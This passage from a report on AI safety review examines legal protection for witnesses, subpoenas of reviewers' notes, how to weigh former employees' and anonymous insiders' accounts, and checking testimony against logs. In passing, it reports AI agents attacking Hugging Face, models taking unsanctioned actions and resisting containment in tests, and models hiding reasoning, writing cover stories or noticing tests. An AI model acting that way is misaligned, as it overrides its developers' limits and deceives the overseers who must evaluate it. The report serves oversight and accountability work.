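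Prosecutors used the film at trial, and a jury acquitted Hill in 2019. The coroner, who had to establish how the men died, later asked the High Court for protected material too, but it refused in 2022. Without that material, the coroner concluded that the men had been unlawfully killed.

The Shoreham ruling protected what the pilot said and let the police have evidence that existed independently of him. The same division would suit an AI review. An engineer's explanation of why she restarted a test would be privileged, while the log of the restart would remain available to a court.

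### Does privilege make witnesses more candid?

There is little evidence that legal protection makes witnesses more candid. Gehman wrote that a chilling effect "will certainly occur" if statements became public, but gave no data. Nobody appears to have tested this by questioning similar witnesses, with and without legal protection, about events whose facts the researchers already knew.

Denmark offers some indirect evidence. In 2001 it gave air traffic controllers confidentiality and immunity from punishment for mistakes they reported. According to the industry guide *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), they filed more than 900 reports in the first year, compared with about 15 the year before. However, the same law made it an offence not to report, so these protections can't explain the whole increase. The law also concerned written reports, and people can more easily skip filing a report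 than leave an interviewer's question unanswered.

Survey researchers have tested promises of confidentiality, though not legal privilege. Eleanor Singer, Dawn Von Thurn and Esther Miller reviewed the experiments in 1995 and found that a promise slightly improved responses to sensitive questions but made no significant difference to other questions.

The US inquiries suggest that investigators can learn a lot without keeping testimony secret. Boisjoly, McDonald and Lund gave the Rogers Commission damaging testimony that it then published, and people still talk to the NTSB. But those witnesses spoke after fatal accidents, often to investigators who could have compelled them to testify. Someone with a private doubt about a model that has harmed nobody can more easily stay silent, and no public record shows what she left out.

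Even a small effect could be worth having. In the earlier example of the 30-person release team, if legal protection raised each worried member's willingness to speak from 50% to 60%, the chance of hearing their concern would rise from 81% to 88%. Whether that justifies keeping evidence from victims depends on how much the victims lose as a result.

### Objections from victims, courts and the press

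For bereaved families, the safety investigation may provide the only competent account of how someone died. They can usually read its report, but not the statement in which a technician admitted seeing a warning. The standard defence of this privilege is that families can question the technician in a separate legal case, which works when somebody runs a second investigation, as the Air Force did after Hoover's accident. Without a second investigation, privilege may leave families with much less, so a law that creates it should also require the company to preserve the underlying records for them.

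Judges also object that an absolute privilege would help a witness mislead the court if she told investigators that she knew about a fault and then told a jury that she didn't. Her statement to investigators, taken within days, may be more accurate than testimony given three years later, after she has talked to lawyers. Canada deals with this by allowing prosecutions for perjury and for giving contradictory evidence, and most other countries leave judges some power to order disclosure. That power also weakens the protection offered to witnesses, since investigators can't tell them in advance how a judge will use it.

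Journalists object that they can't check whether investigators summarised secret testimony fairly. Gehman's practice of corroborating what witnesses said and publishing the result partly addresses this. It works for a group event, such as a sham meeting that ten people attended, but less well for a private conversation. Investigators could also publish anonymous extracts, or release the statements after a few decades.

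Privilege could also shelter people who did something much worse than make a mistake. Flight Safety Foundation quotes Kenneth Quinn, a lawyer on the industry's task force on the subject, as saying, "We're not going to have immunity nor should we". He accepted that prosecutors have a proper role where an investigation reveals wilful misconduct or gross negligence. But an engineer has to decide whether to talk before anyone has judged whether there was gross negligence.

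### A private reviewer's notes at an AI company

None of these laws covers a firm or non-profit that reviews an AI developer under contract. The reviewer can promise some of the same protection, but the promise doesn't bind people who haven't signed the contract.

| Protection | What a private reviewer can arrange | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| From public release | A promise not to publish names or notes | The promise does not bind a court or Congress, which could make the notes public |
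| From use in court | A promise to contest a demand for the notes and to warn the interviewee | A privilege that would let the reviewer refuse |
| From discipline | A waiver in which the company promises not to punish participants | A law that forbids the employer to use the statement |
| From prosecution | Nothing | Any limit on what prosecutors may use |

A private promise of confidentiality may not protect interviews from a subpoena, as Boston College, a US university, found. Between 2001 and 2006, its Belfast Project interviewed former members of Northern Ireland's paramilitary groups, who understood that their tapes would stay secret until they died. In 2011, US prosecutors acting for the police in Northern Ireland subpoenaed some of the tapes. The researchers fought the demand and lost in a federal appeals court, though another ruling reduced the number of interviews the college had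 to hand over. The police then used the material to investigate living people.

An AI reviewer could face a similar demand. Two METR staff and a contractor spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which examined the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The contract let OpenAI redact non-public information from the published report, but it could not stop a third party from demanding the notes. *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) lists inquiries into the incident by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission, a coalition of state attorneys general and four state attorneys general acting individually. No demand for METR's notes appears to have become public, but several of these bodies can issue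 subpoenas, and the nine researchers are obvious witnesses.

A company might suggest hiring the reviewer through its law firm, so that attorney-client privilege would cover the notes. This would make matters worse for the engineer, because the privilege would belong to the company, which could waive it to blame her or invoke it to keep what she said secret.

Reviewers can better protect witnesses by keeping less information. They can record the fact that needs checking without recording who mentioned it, store names separately, and delete rough notes on a schedule fixed before the review starts. They must stop deleting once they foresee a lawsuit or an official inquiry, because destroying evidence at that point can be a crime. They should also tell witnesses accurately what they are promising, for example: "We will not give the company your name or our notes. A court or public body may be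 able to force us to hand them over, and we will warn you if the law allows it."

Congress has already given some private researchers stronger legal protection. The US National Institutes of Health issues certificates of confidentiality, which let health researchers refuse most demands for information that identifies their participants, even from courts and legislatures. A review of an AI model's biological safeguards would probably not qualify as health research, but the certificates show that legal privilege can extend beyond government investigators.

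### Proposals for an AI incident investigator

After the Hugging Face attack, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI called for a federal body to investigate serious AI incidents (The Guardian, 8 September, described in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, 2026). The body could compel documents and testimony and bring in outside experts such as METR, but could open an investigation only after a clear trigger. They also write that "certain confidential information can receive statutory protection". They offer this to protect developers' legitimate interests, so it seems meant more for trade secrets than for an engineer's admissions. Their model is the NTSB, which publishes what witnesses tell it, so copying it exactly would give staff little reason to be more candid.

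*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes an agency that would investigate the causes of the most extreme incidents and then require developers to improve their security and safety procedures. This agency would have more power than the NTSB, which can only recommend changes. Requiring changes will get faster results, but staff may speak less freely if their answers could lead directly to an order against their employer. The agency could reduce this problem by having one team conduct interviews and another issue orders.

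Official proposals have focused on reporting incidents and preserving records. The White House's Super Intelligence Force told developers in October 2026 to disclose incidents immediately and put the defence official Emil Michael in charge of designing the process, according to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026). A House bill would make companies report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security and preserve evidence such as model weights (Office of Rep. Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*). The FRONTIER bill would set a 72-hour deadline for reports (*Congress moves at tech pace*). These measures would give investigators better records to ask about, but they don't protect anyone who explains them.

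DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* that in November lawmakers from both parties proposed a review board for cyber and AI incidents. The government's earlier Cyber Safety Review Board, which lost its members in January 2025, could not compel testimony and relied on companies to cooperate. A new board with that power would have a stronger reason to offer witnesses legal protection in return.

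No AI proposal made public by early December 2026 appears to offer staff all four protections. A law could do so by combining rules that already work elsewhere, such as Canada's ban on using a statement against the speaker, Australia's rule for compelled answers and the European ban on workplace penalties. It should protect the engineer's statement but not the company's existing logs and emails, or a developer could hide a damaging record by handing it to the investigator. It would also have to name private reviewers, or it would protect an engineer who speaks to a federal investigator after an attack but not one who speaks to an outside auditor who might help prevent it.

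## Former employees and anonymous insiders as sources

No law yet protects what an engineer tells a private reviewer, so an engineer with something damaging to say may wait until she has left the company, or talk to a journalist who won't print her name. AI staff did both repeatedly between 2024 and 2026. The company doesn't choose these witnesses and has no lawyer present when they speak, but a reviewer often can't tell how much the witnesses saw for themselves.

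### What people can say once they have left

A former employee no longer risks dismissal or a manager's irritation. She may still owe the company confidentiality and own some of its shares, so she usually has something to lose, though less than a current employee. Jacob Coxon gave up more than most. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reports that he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested.

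People who have changed employers can also compare companies. Coxon had previously worked at OpenAI, and eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits* quotes him calling Anthropic "far and away the most responsible player" of the two. A reviewer with access to only one developer would struggle to get such a comparison any other way. But the comparison is uneven, because Coxon knew Anthropic for only four months and OpenAI only as it was before he left.

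Some former employees want to go on record. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 and planned to explain his decision later, but Coxon's resignation prompted him to do it sooner (Benton, 2026, *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*). People like this are easy to recruit for an interview. But someone who has published an account has a position to defend, and may find it harder to tell a reviewer that part of it was wrong.

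Most employees who leave publish nothing, so a reviewer has to look for them. The company can supply a list of everyone who left the release team in the past year, but the reviewer should contact them directly so that the company doesn't learn who agreed to talk. The company's secrecy waiver has to cover former employees too.

### What weakens a leaver's account

Knowledge of how a developer works goes out of date quickly. Suppose a company releases a model every three months and each time has a one-in-five chance of replacing a particular test procedure. Six months after an engineer leaves, there is a 64% chance that the procedure she remembers is still in use. After 18 months the chance is 0.8^6, or about 26%. Her knowledge of past events, such as seeing someone skip a check before a launch in 2024, doesn't go out of date in this way, although her memory of the details will fade.

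A new job, or a grievance about how the old one ended, can give a former employee a reason to criticise the company, but neither makes their account false. Someone whose team the company has just closed may be angry about it and also know better than anyone what work stopped.

Retained shares usually give former employees a reason not to criticize the company. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Anthropic, made a sworn declaration against Sam Altman in 2025. Goldman (2025), in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*, quotes him as saying that a large part of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity, so he stood to lose a lot if the lawsuit succeeded. That makes his criticism more credible, although he also worked for a competitor. Coxon still held OpenAI equity when he called Anthropic the more responsible company, so he too was speaking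 against one of his interests. For the same reason, a reviewer should put little weight on the silence of a former employee who still owns shares.

Employees who leave also differ from those who stay. Suppose a developer has 1,000 staff, 100 of whom are deeply worried about safety. Over a year, 30 of the worried people leave and ten of them explain why in public. Of the other 900, 90 leave and one writes about it. Ten of the 11 public accounts then come from worried people, who made up only 10% of the staff. The departures also distort interviews with current staff, because only about 8% of those who remain are worried, even though nothing has become safer. If the company doesn't hire equally worried replacements, that share will keep falling each year, and a reviewer who talks only to current employees will hear less and less concern.

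### OpenAI's former staff, from the open letter to the trial

The June 2024 open letter on the right to warn about AI was mostly about confidentiality. OpenAI had in effect conceded part of that complaint a month earlier by changing its exit agreements. The letter's warnings about the technology were predictions, which nobody could confirm or refute at the time.

Microsoft did respond to one specific claim from former insiders, that it had tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India without clearance from a safety board the two companies ran jointly. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the letter, described the episode as "kind of completely ignored". Madhyamam, summarising an investigation by The New Yorker, reports that Microsoft at first denied using GPT-4 in India and later confirmed it. A reviewer should therefore not drop a former employee's claim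 merely because a company spokesman has denied it. However, Microsoft confirmed only that the test took place, so Hilton's view of how people at OpenAI reacted has to rest on other evidence.

In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked to file a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Musk, a co-founder who now runs a competing AI developer, accused OpenAI of betraying its non-profit mission, and the twelve agreed with that accusation. Most of them had worked on safety, alignment or policy. Four of them, Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders and Carroll Wainwright, were also among the seven people who signed the 2024 letter by name, so a reviewer who treated the letter and the brief as independent sources would count these four twice.

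Markov went furthest in his declaration, writing that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew of the exit agreements. He concluded that Altman was probably misleading staff about other things too, including OpenAI's commitment to its charter. The first claim concerns something Markov could have witnessed, but the second is an inference about character, and a reviewer would need separate evidence for it. Goldman reports that OpenAI did not respond directly to the allegations about Altman. The company said that its non-profit would remain and that its commercial arm was adopting the same structure as Anthropic, where some of the former employees now worked.

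Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to accept the brief because it contained factual assertions and did not help with the legal questions before her. She did not rule on whether the assertions were true. They belonged in a trial, where the other side could cross-examine the witnesses. The trial began a year later.

Rosie Campbell, one of the twelve, testified on 7 May 2026. She had belonged to OpenAI's AGI Readiness Team, which studied the risks of AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks. According to Piedmont Exedra, she told the jury that the company had become less focused on research and more on products, and that she left after it decided to dissolve her team. Under cross-examination she agreed that commercial AI products need huge amounts of computing power, but did not agree that the mission necessarily did. Her information was first-hand but about 18 months old, so it would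 help a reviewer understand OpenAI in 2024 much more than its release process in 2026.

The most specific safety allegation came from Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff* that Murati said in a recorded deposition that Altman had told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. Asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she said no. Murati heard Altman's claim directly, but the lawyers would know best whether they had cleared the model, so a reviewer would go to them next. Murati now runs another AI company, Thinking Machines Lab, but she testified under penalty of perjury.

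Tasha McCauley, a former board member, gave both firsthand and secondhand evidence in one deposition. She said from her own experience as a director that the board had "real doubts" about whether it could trust what Altman told it. She also passed on what people had told the board about a "toxic culture" in which others copied his dishonesty.

Altman rebutted his former colleagues in his own testimony (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's "chief futurist" was one of several witnesses who disputed the claim that the company had abandoned its safety commitments (Miller, 2026). He recalled that Musk had called him a "jackass" at a company-wide meeting for questioning Musk's own commitment to AI safety. Each side chose witnesses who suited its case, so their numbers are not evidence of what most staff thought.

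The jury rejected Musk's claims against OpenAI after two hours because he had sued too late (Fortune, 2026). It did not rule on the merits, so a reviewer can't cite the verdict as evidence that Murati or Campbell was wrong.

### The resignations of 2026

On 9 February 2026, Mrinank Sharma published his resignation letter to colleagues at Anthropic. The same week, Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI and explained why in The New York Times, citing "deep reservations" about its plans for advertising and about ChatGPT's potential to manipulate users. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) describes both departures. Hitzig's essay compared OpenAI's mistakes with Facebook's in its title, which ABC15's *AI safety shake-up* quotes.

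It is easy to read too much into these resignations. Sharma was leaving partly to write poetry, according to Axios' *AI+* (2026). Entrepreneur's article also includes two co-founders of Musk's company xAI who quit within 24 hours of each other, but a departure is testimony only if the person says what they saw. Hitzig worried mainly about what advertising would do to ChatGPT in future. Her time at OpenAI qualified her to make that prediction, but she could not know it was right. Another report from that week is easier to check. OpenAI had dismantled its mission alignment team, according to the newsletter Platformer, as cited in Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026). A reviewer could ask for the team's list of unfinished work and find out who took it over.

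The September resignations were much more alarming in tone. Coxon wrote that those who build AI "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity this decade, and his post drew more than 115 million views. Yet he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors. He feared it would have to, because a company under pressure to race ends up skipping steps in oversight. A reviewer could therefore cite Coxon for the pressure he felt and for his statement that models now routinely notice when someone is testing them, but not for any breach of Anthropic's rules.

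Benton went to METR. International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026) reports that Josh Engels left Google that September, also for independent safety research. Benton's essay likewise describes no broken rule. He argues that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety, and that Anthropic has avoided an incident as severe as OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face "partly" through luck. That remark is a useful lead because luck implies near misses. A reviewer could ask Anthropic's engineers which incidents might have gone much worse and what stopped them.

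Benton also writes that many of his former colleagues are terrified by the risks of what they are building. This is his impression of other people's beliefs, but he names Evan Hubinger, his former manager, who has publicly put the chance that AI kills everyone above 10%. A reviewer can ask Hubinger directly. Fortune (2026) quotes a broader claim made after Coxon's resignation, that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If so, the pattern at AI developers would be the reverse of that at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, where managers were happier about safety than their staff were. The comparison is imperfect, because a manager can be terrified of AI in general and still think her own company handles it well. An anonymous survey that recorded seniority could measure both attitudes.

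### More than two dozen anonymous sources

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November 2026, reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. The article cites more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. They told Mills that these models were far more powerful than the public ones and difficult, "if not impossible", to contain or control in internal tests. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

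OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. Its spokesperson also pointed to delays in training a recent model, which had allowed more time for security work. In the replies Mills quotes, neither company disputed that employees hold these fears. Their silence on this point is weak confirmation at best, since companies often avoid discussing unreleased products.

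Anthropic's publications support part of the story. In August, Anthropic disclosed an unreleased "Model 2", used heavily inside the company, which brought a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the improvement was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos, and that Anthropic described Model 2 as one of many exploratory versions it never intended to release. A company can therefore hold back a stronger model for reasons other than fear of it. The models that alarmed people in November may also have been newer than Model 2.

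An earlier Axios article, *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (August 2026), reported the same mood, quoting an unnamed source who described "a lot of real concern internally" after the Hugging Face attack. Readers can't tell whether this person was also one of Mills's sources, so the two articles might partly rest on the same testimony.

Journalists usually know who their anonymous sources are, but a reviewer who reads the article doesn't. Some of Mills's 25 sources on the debate about training worked outside the companies. The number of sources doesn't measure how common the worry is. If all 25 had been employees and the two companies had 5,000 staff between them, they would have been 0.5% of the workforce. The sources might also have been repeating one another's impressions of the same test. Their motives are unclear too, because someone who wants to stop a release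 and someone who wants to impress investors would both describe the models as extraordinarily powerful.

The article is still useful, mainly as a source of questions. A reviewer can reasonably conclude from it that staff at both companies are arguing about whether to release or even train these models, especially since Anthropic's alignment lead wrote publicly in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". It is not enough evidence to conclude that a particular model is uncontrollable, or that most staff think so.

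| What the sources told Mills | Other public evidence | A question for current staff |
|---|---|---|
| Both companies have far stronger models than they have released | Anthropic disclosed Model 2 in August, but reported a moderate improvement | What can the internal model you use do that the public one can't? |
| The models are hard or impossible to contain in tests | The Hugging Face attack; 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models in tests by the UK AI Security Institute | What happened the last time a model got round a restriction in a test? |
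| The most advanced models hide their reasoning or write cover stories | Coxon says that models notice tests, which is a related but different claim | Which transcript convinced you, and who else has read it? |
| Executives may choose profit over safety | OpenAI cites new requirements, and Anthropic cites delayed training | What did you last ask for on safety grounds, and what was the answer? |

### From a leaver's account to a question for current staff

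If an engineer who left a developer in April tells a reviewer in November that her old team had stopped repeating test runs that crashed, the reviewer should first ask when she last ran such a test, on which model, and when the team stopped repeating them. Checking dates also exposes errors in second-hand reports. According to Piedmont Exedra's account of the Musk trial, Campbell learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would disband its superalignment team, but the company had already disbanded it in May 2024. The mistake could be hers or the reporter's, and only the transcript would show which.

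Next, the reviewer goes through the account and marks what the source saw firsthand. The source may have skipped the reruns herself in February, watched a colleague skip them in March, and heard from a friend in August that nothing had changed. Only the friend's report concerns the current process, and it is hearsay. The reviewer can ask the source to invite the friend to get in touch, but shouldn't press her for the friend's name.

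Questions about incentives are less awkward if the reviewer asks every former employee in the same words. They should cover shares in the old company and its competitors, the new employer, any legal dispute, and how the job ended. It also helps to ask what the company did well. Someone who can describe only failures may still be right about all of them, but the reviewer will want more support before relying on their account. The answers should affect how thoroughly the reviewer checks a claim, but not whether the reviewer looks into it at all.

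The reviewer then asks several current engineers what happened the last time a run crashed, without mentioning April or a former colleague. If they say they always repeat the run, the former employee may have been wrong, or the team may have changed its habits after she left. Asking when and why the rule last changed can show which is true. If they describe the same shortcut, the reviewer can report it as current practice based on their accounts and leave the former employee out of the report, which also protects her.

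It is best to interview former employees before current staff, because their accounts show where to look. They can also tell the reviewer which questions a company tends to avoid with its standard answers. The danger is that a vivid story from an articulate former employee will shape the rest of the review, which is another reason to have a colleague who hasn't heard it conduct some of the later interviews.

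### Reviewers who used to work for a developer

Former employees also become reviewers. Benton is one example. Others are Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Miles Brundage, whose institute tested a Google model in 2026. Both once worked at OpenAI. They know how a training run works and when a vague answer needs a follow-up question. Few people gain this experience without working for a developer, so a ban on hiring former employees would leave reviewers much less able to understand what staff tell them.

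Former employees who act as reviewers have conflicts of interest that can bias them for or against a company. One may go easy on former friends, protect her own old work, or hope to return to the company. Another may want to justify having left. Benton has said publicly that AI companies are on course to impose an unprecedented level of risk on society, and a company that received a bad review from him could say he had already made up his mind. Someone reviewing a former employer's competitor may still hold shares in the former employer that would gain from a harsh report.

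Financial auditing has a workable rule for part of this problem. Under US securities regulations, an accounting firm may hire a client's former employee, but that person may not take part in or influence an audit of any period in which they worked for the client. The same rule would have kept Benton off METR's November study of Anthropic, which compared the company's recent progress with its progress since 2024. He could have been a witness for the study instead, but he would have needed Anthropic's permission because he presumably still owes the company confidentiality.

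The rule needs some adjustment for AI because a model released in December may use work done in the spring. It would be safer to exclude people from reviewing any model, safeguard or policy they worked on, regardless of when the company released it. They should also sell their shares in the developer and its competitors, or stay out of the review if they can't. For other conflicts of interest, disclosure and a second reviewer without such ties are probably enough. METR used both when a member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic.

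A former employee who reviews her old company should keep her memories out of the findings. If she remembers that a monitoring tool often failed, she can suggest that the team examine it, but a colleague should check independently whether it still fails. Otherwise the team would be relying on an old, untested account from one of its own members.

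## Checking testimony against documents and technical evidence

When an interviewee says that a monitoring tool often failed, the reviewer has to find out whether it did. How the person looked or sounded is little help. In *Accuracy of deception judgments* (2006), Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 people who tried to tell lies from truths without training or special aids. On average they were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 61% of truths but only 47% of lies.

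If ten of a reviewer's 100 interviewees lie, and he spots lies as well as the average person in those studies, he will suspect about 40 people. Only about five of them will be liars.

Experience doesn't seem to make people better at detecting lies. Across 108 studies, neither experience nor confidence was significantly related to accuracy, and police officers and judges did no better than students. In a Swedish experiment, 30 criminal investigators with an average of nearly 22 years in the police questioned mock suspects however they liked, and judged 56.7% of them correctly.

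People also rely on misleading signs. When researchers asked people around the world how they could tell someone was lying, the most common answer was a lack of eye contact. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) found that people strongly associate lying with seeming incompetent, with a correlation of 0.59. An engineer who is afraid of losing her job may well look away and muddle her dates, so a reviewer who judged people by their manner would tend to distrust those taking the biggest risk. He would also miss honest mistakes, such as Anthropic's "negligible" answer about training pressure, because a person who believes a false statement isn't trying to hide anything.

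### Hearing the account before showing the records

Psychologists have had more success with a technique called the strategic use of evidence. The interviewer reads the evidence beforehand, asks for a free account, then asks specific questions that touch on the evidence without revealing it, and only then shows it. If a witness saw the suspect's car near the crime scene, for example, the interviewer asks whether the suspect owns a car, what it looks like and where it was that day. Innocent people usually mention such facts because they see no reason to avoid them. Liars who don't know what evidence there is tend to leave the facts out or deny them, and so contradict the evidence.

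Maria Hartwig and her colleagues tested the technique in 2006 with 82 Swedish police trainees, half of whom had about three hours of training in it. Each trainee interviewed one mock suspect, who had either committed a staged theft or done something innocent that left similar traces. The trained group judged 85.4% of suspects correctly (35 of 41), and the untrained group 56.1% (23 of 41). With so few interviews, the trained group's true accuracy could plausibly be from about 72% to 93%.

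Later research supports the principle but leaves the size of the benefit uncertain. Oleszkiewicz and Watson's *A meta-analytic review of the timing for disclosing evidence when interviewing suspects* (2021) found that guilty suspects contradicted the evidence more often when interviewers disclosed it late or gradually rather than at the start. It also found signs that small studies had inflated some of the effects.

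*Using large language model based AI suspects to train strategic use of evidence* (Li, Granhag and colleagues, 2026) tested 78 members of the public in three groups of 26. The untrained group correctly judged whether a mock suspect was lying 46.2% of the time. The group given written and video instruction was right 61.5% of the time, which was not a significant improvement. The group that also practised on two AI-simulated suspects and received feedback was right 88.5% of the time. Almost all of the gain came from recognising honest people. The group that had practised correctly identified all 13 of its truthful suspects, while the untrained group identified only three of 13. If this result holds up, the technique would mainly help reviewers avoid suspecting honest staff.

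Most of the people a reviewer interviews have nothing to hide, but it still makes sense to hear their accounts before showing them documents, because seeing a document too early can contaminate their memory. *Disclosing Evidence in Investigative Interviews* adds that revealing too much evidence early often produces unreliable statements and makes it easier for interviewees to deceive convincingly. Suppose the reviewer has a log of interrupted test runs. He first asks the engineer to describe the test, then asks what happened to any runs that stopped early. If she doesn't mention the interruptions, he can say that he has information about some of them before he shows her the log with dates and times.

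The reviewer should be more cautious than the police about what a contradiction means, because the engineer may be describing one of forty similar runs from last spring, whereas the mock suspects had just done one memorable thing. It is also fairer to tell her at the start that he has read some of the records and will show them to her later, so that she doesn't feel he has trapped her.

### From a statement to the records behind it

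A reviewer can't check "The biological test was a mess" as it stands. The reviewer has to ask what happened, then divide the answer into separate claims about events that should each have left their own trace. The table divides up a fuller account that the engineer in the invented release might give.

| Claim | Record it should have left | Someone who would know independently |
|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the attempts crashed | Run log, with the way each attempt ended | The engineer who keeps the computers running |
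| The scoring program counted crashes as failures | Code history, with the date and author of each change | The colleague who approved the change |
| The released model had more training than the tested one | Training configuration and the identifiers of both versions | Whoever prepared the model for release |
| Nobody on the committee opened the transcripts | Access log for the folder | The committee's secretary |
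| Her team leader told her not to repeat the runs | Message thread | Another person in the thread |

The reviewer then has to get the records without revealing who prompted the request. The timing of a request can expose a source, so it is safer to send a standard request before the first interview that covers the logs, code history and messages for every test in the release. If something new comes up, he can ask for the relevant type of record for all the tests. Direct access to the company's systems is best because he can look things up himself, although the company may be able to see which files he opened.

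A record supports the engineer's statement only if it doesn't depend on her. An incident report she wrote is her testimony in another form. A log the testing team can edit is weaker evidence than one kept by a different team, so the reviewer might check the run log against the bill for computing time.

Next he looks for a witness who did not learn the fact from her. If he asks her who else knows about the crashes, she may name friends she has told. He can use the access log to find people who opened the results before she had discussed them with anyone. He asks each of them what they remember about the test and how they know it, without mentioning crashes.

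Even a fully confirmed claim may matter less than it seemed. Suppose 20 of 100 attempts crashed and the model succeeded in eight of the other 80. Counting crashes as failures gives a success rate of 8%, and leaving them out gives 10%, a difference that would rarely change a release decision. But if the crashes happened mostly on the tasks the model was best at, the true rate could be much higher, and only new runs could establish it.

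### What a confirmation is worth

Suppose the company claims that its staff repeat every crashed run, and that the reviewer is 80% confident of this before the interviews. Staff would confirm the claim 95% of the time if it were true. If it were false, they would still confirm it 60% of the time, because some would be loyal or afraid and others would know only the official rule. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives his confidence after one confirmation:

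(0.80 × 0.95) / (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.60) ≈ 0.86.

The calculation is easier with odds. Confidence of 80% means odds of 4 to 1 that the claim is true. Each independent confirmation multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.60, or about 1.58, so three of them raise the odds to about 16 to 1. A contradiction multiplies the odds by 0.05/0.40, or one eighth, which changes them from 4 to 1 in favour to 2 to 1 against.

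| What the reviewer hears | Confidence that the claim is true |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 80% |
| One confirmation | 86% |
| Three independent confirmations | 94% |
| Three people repeating one briefing | 86% |
| One contradiction | 33% |
| Three independent confirmations and one contradiction | 66% |

A contradiction is stronger evidence than a confirmation because it is much rarer when the claim is true than when it is false. The reviewer expects to hear "yes" in most interviews whether or not staff repeat the runs, so that answer is weak evidence. He would hear "no" in one interview in 20 if the claim were true and in eight in 20 if it were false. With these figures, five independent confirmations are needed to outweigh one contradiction.

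This assumes that staff rarely contradict a true claim by mistake. If they did so 20% of the time, perhaps because they misunderstood the question or knew only an old procedure, one contradiction would lower the reviewer's confidence in the claim only to 67%. Before giving a contradiction full weight, the reviewer should ask how the person knows and which runs they mean.

Confirmations lose most of their value when witnesses share a source, even if the reviewer only suspects that they do. Suppose there is a 50% chance that, if a claim is false, all three interviewees attended the same misleading briefing and will repeat it. Otherwise, each has a 20% chance of confirming the false claim. Each interviewee would then confirm it 60% of the time, and all three would do so about 50% of the time, compared with 22% if their answers were independent. Their three confirmations would raise the reviewer's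 confidence only to 87%.

A shared fear or financial interest has much the same effect as a shared briefing, so the reviewer should interview people with different interests, such as a contractor or someone who has moved to another team.

Better questions can provide stronger evidence than extra interviews. Suppose the interviewer stops asking whether staff repeat crashed runs and instead asks each person to describe the last one in detail. If 95% of staff could give a convincing account when the claim is true but only 20% could when it is false, one convincing account would raise his confidence from 80% to 95%. That is slightly more than he gained from three people who only said yes.

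All these probabilities are invented, and a reviewer will rarely have good estimates of his own. He can still try several plausible values and see whether his conclusion changes. If it changes when the 60% becomes 80%, he needs a record or a new test before he relies on the claim.

### The Baker Panel at BP's refineries

The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually known as the Baker Panel, interviewed more than 700 people, surveyed the workforce and sent engineers to inspect equipment. It examined safety management and culture at all five of BP's US refineries after an explosion at the Texas City refinery on 23 March 2005 killed 15 people and injured more than 170. BP set up the panel on the urgent recommendation of the US board that investigates chemical accidents, and appointed James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to chair it. Under its charter, the panel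 was not to assign blame or duplicate the investigation of the explosion's causes.

The panel's staff interviewed 360 hourly workers, including 36 contractors, and 349 refinery managers, supervisors and professionals. They chose the hourly employees from lists that BP compiled, jointly with the union at the four unionised refineries. No lawyer or representative of BP or the union attended the hourly workers' interviews. BP's lawyers attended the interviews of senior refinery managers and of any other manager who wanted a lawyer there. The panel believed that both groups had generally been candid, but it based this partly on impressions of a kind that people often get wrong.

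In May 2006, 7,451 of 10,298 employees and contractors (72%) completed an anonymous survey of 65 statements. The panel published no results for groups of fewer than 15. It treated the answers as perceptions because some respondents might not have had first-hand knowledge. It also set a stricter standard than an ordinary staff survey would, saying that managers should pay particular attention wherever more than 25% of answers were unfavourable.

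Technical consultants spent two weeks at each of four refineries to find out whether staff followed the safety systems in practice or had merely "paper systems". At Texas City, the panel relied mainly on a separate audit that BP had agreed to in a legal settlement, and reserved the right to send its own consultants to observe and do extra work. The panel and its staff also reviewed more than 340,000 pages of documents.

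The inspection at Whiting, Indiana, shows why the panel needed technical evidence as well as testimony. Relief valves there had rupture disks beneath them, which are thin barriers that burst when the pressure in a vessel gets too high. The consultants found pressure trapped between several disks and their valves, which can stop a disk from bursting when it should. They then read two years of quarterly operator logs for the tower. Every log recorded higher than intended pressure at seven of the eight places, but the refinery had not corrected this serious hazard.

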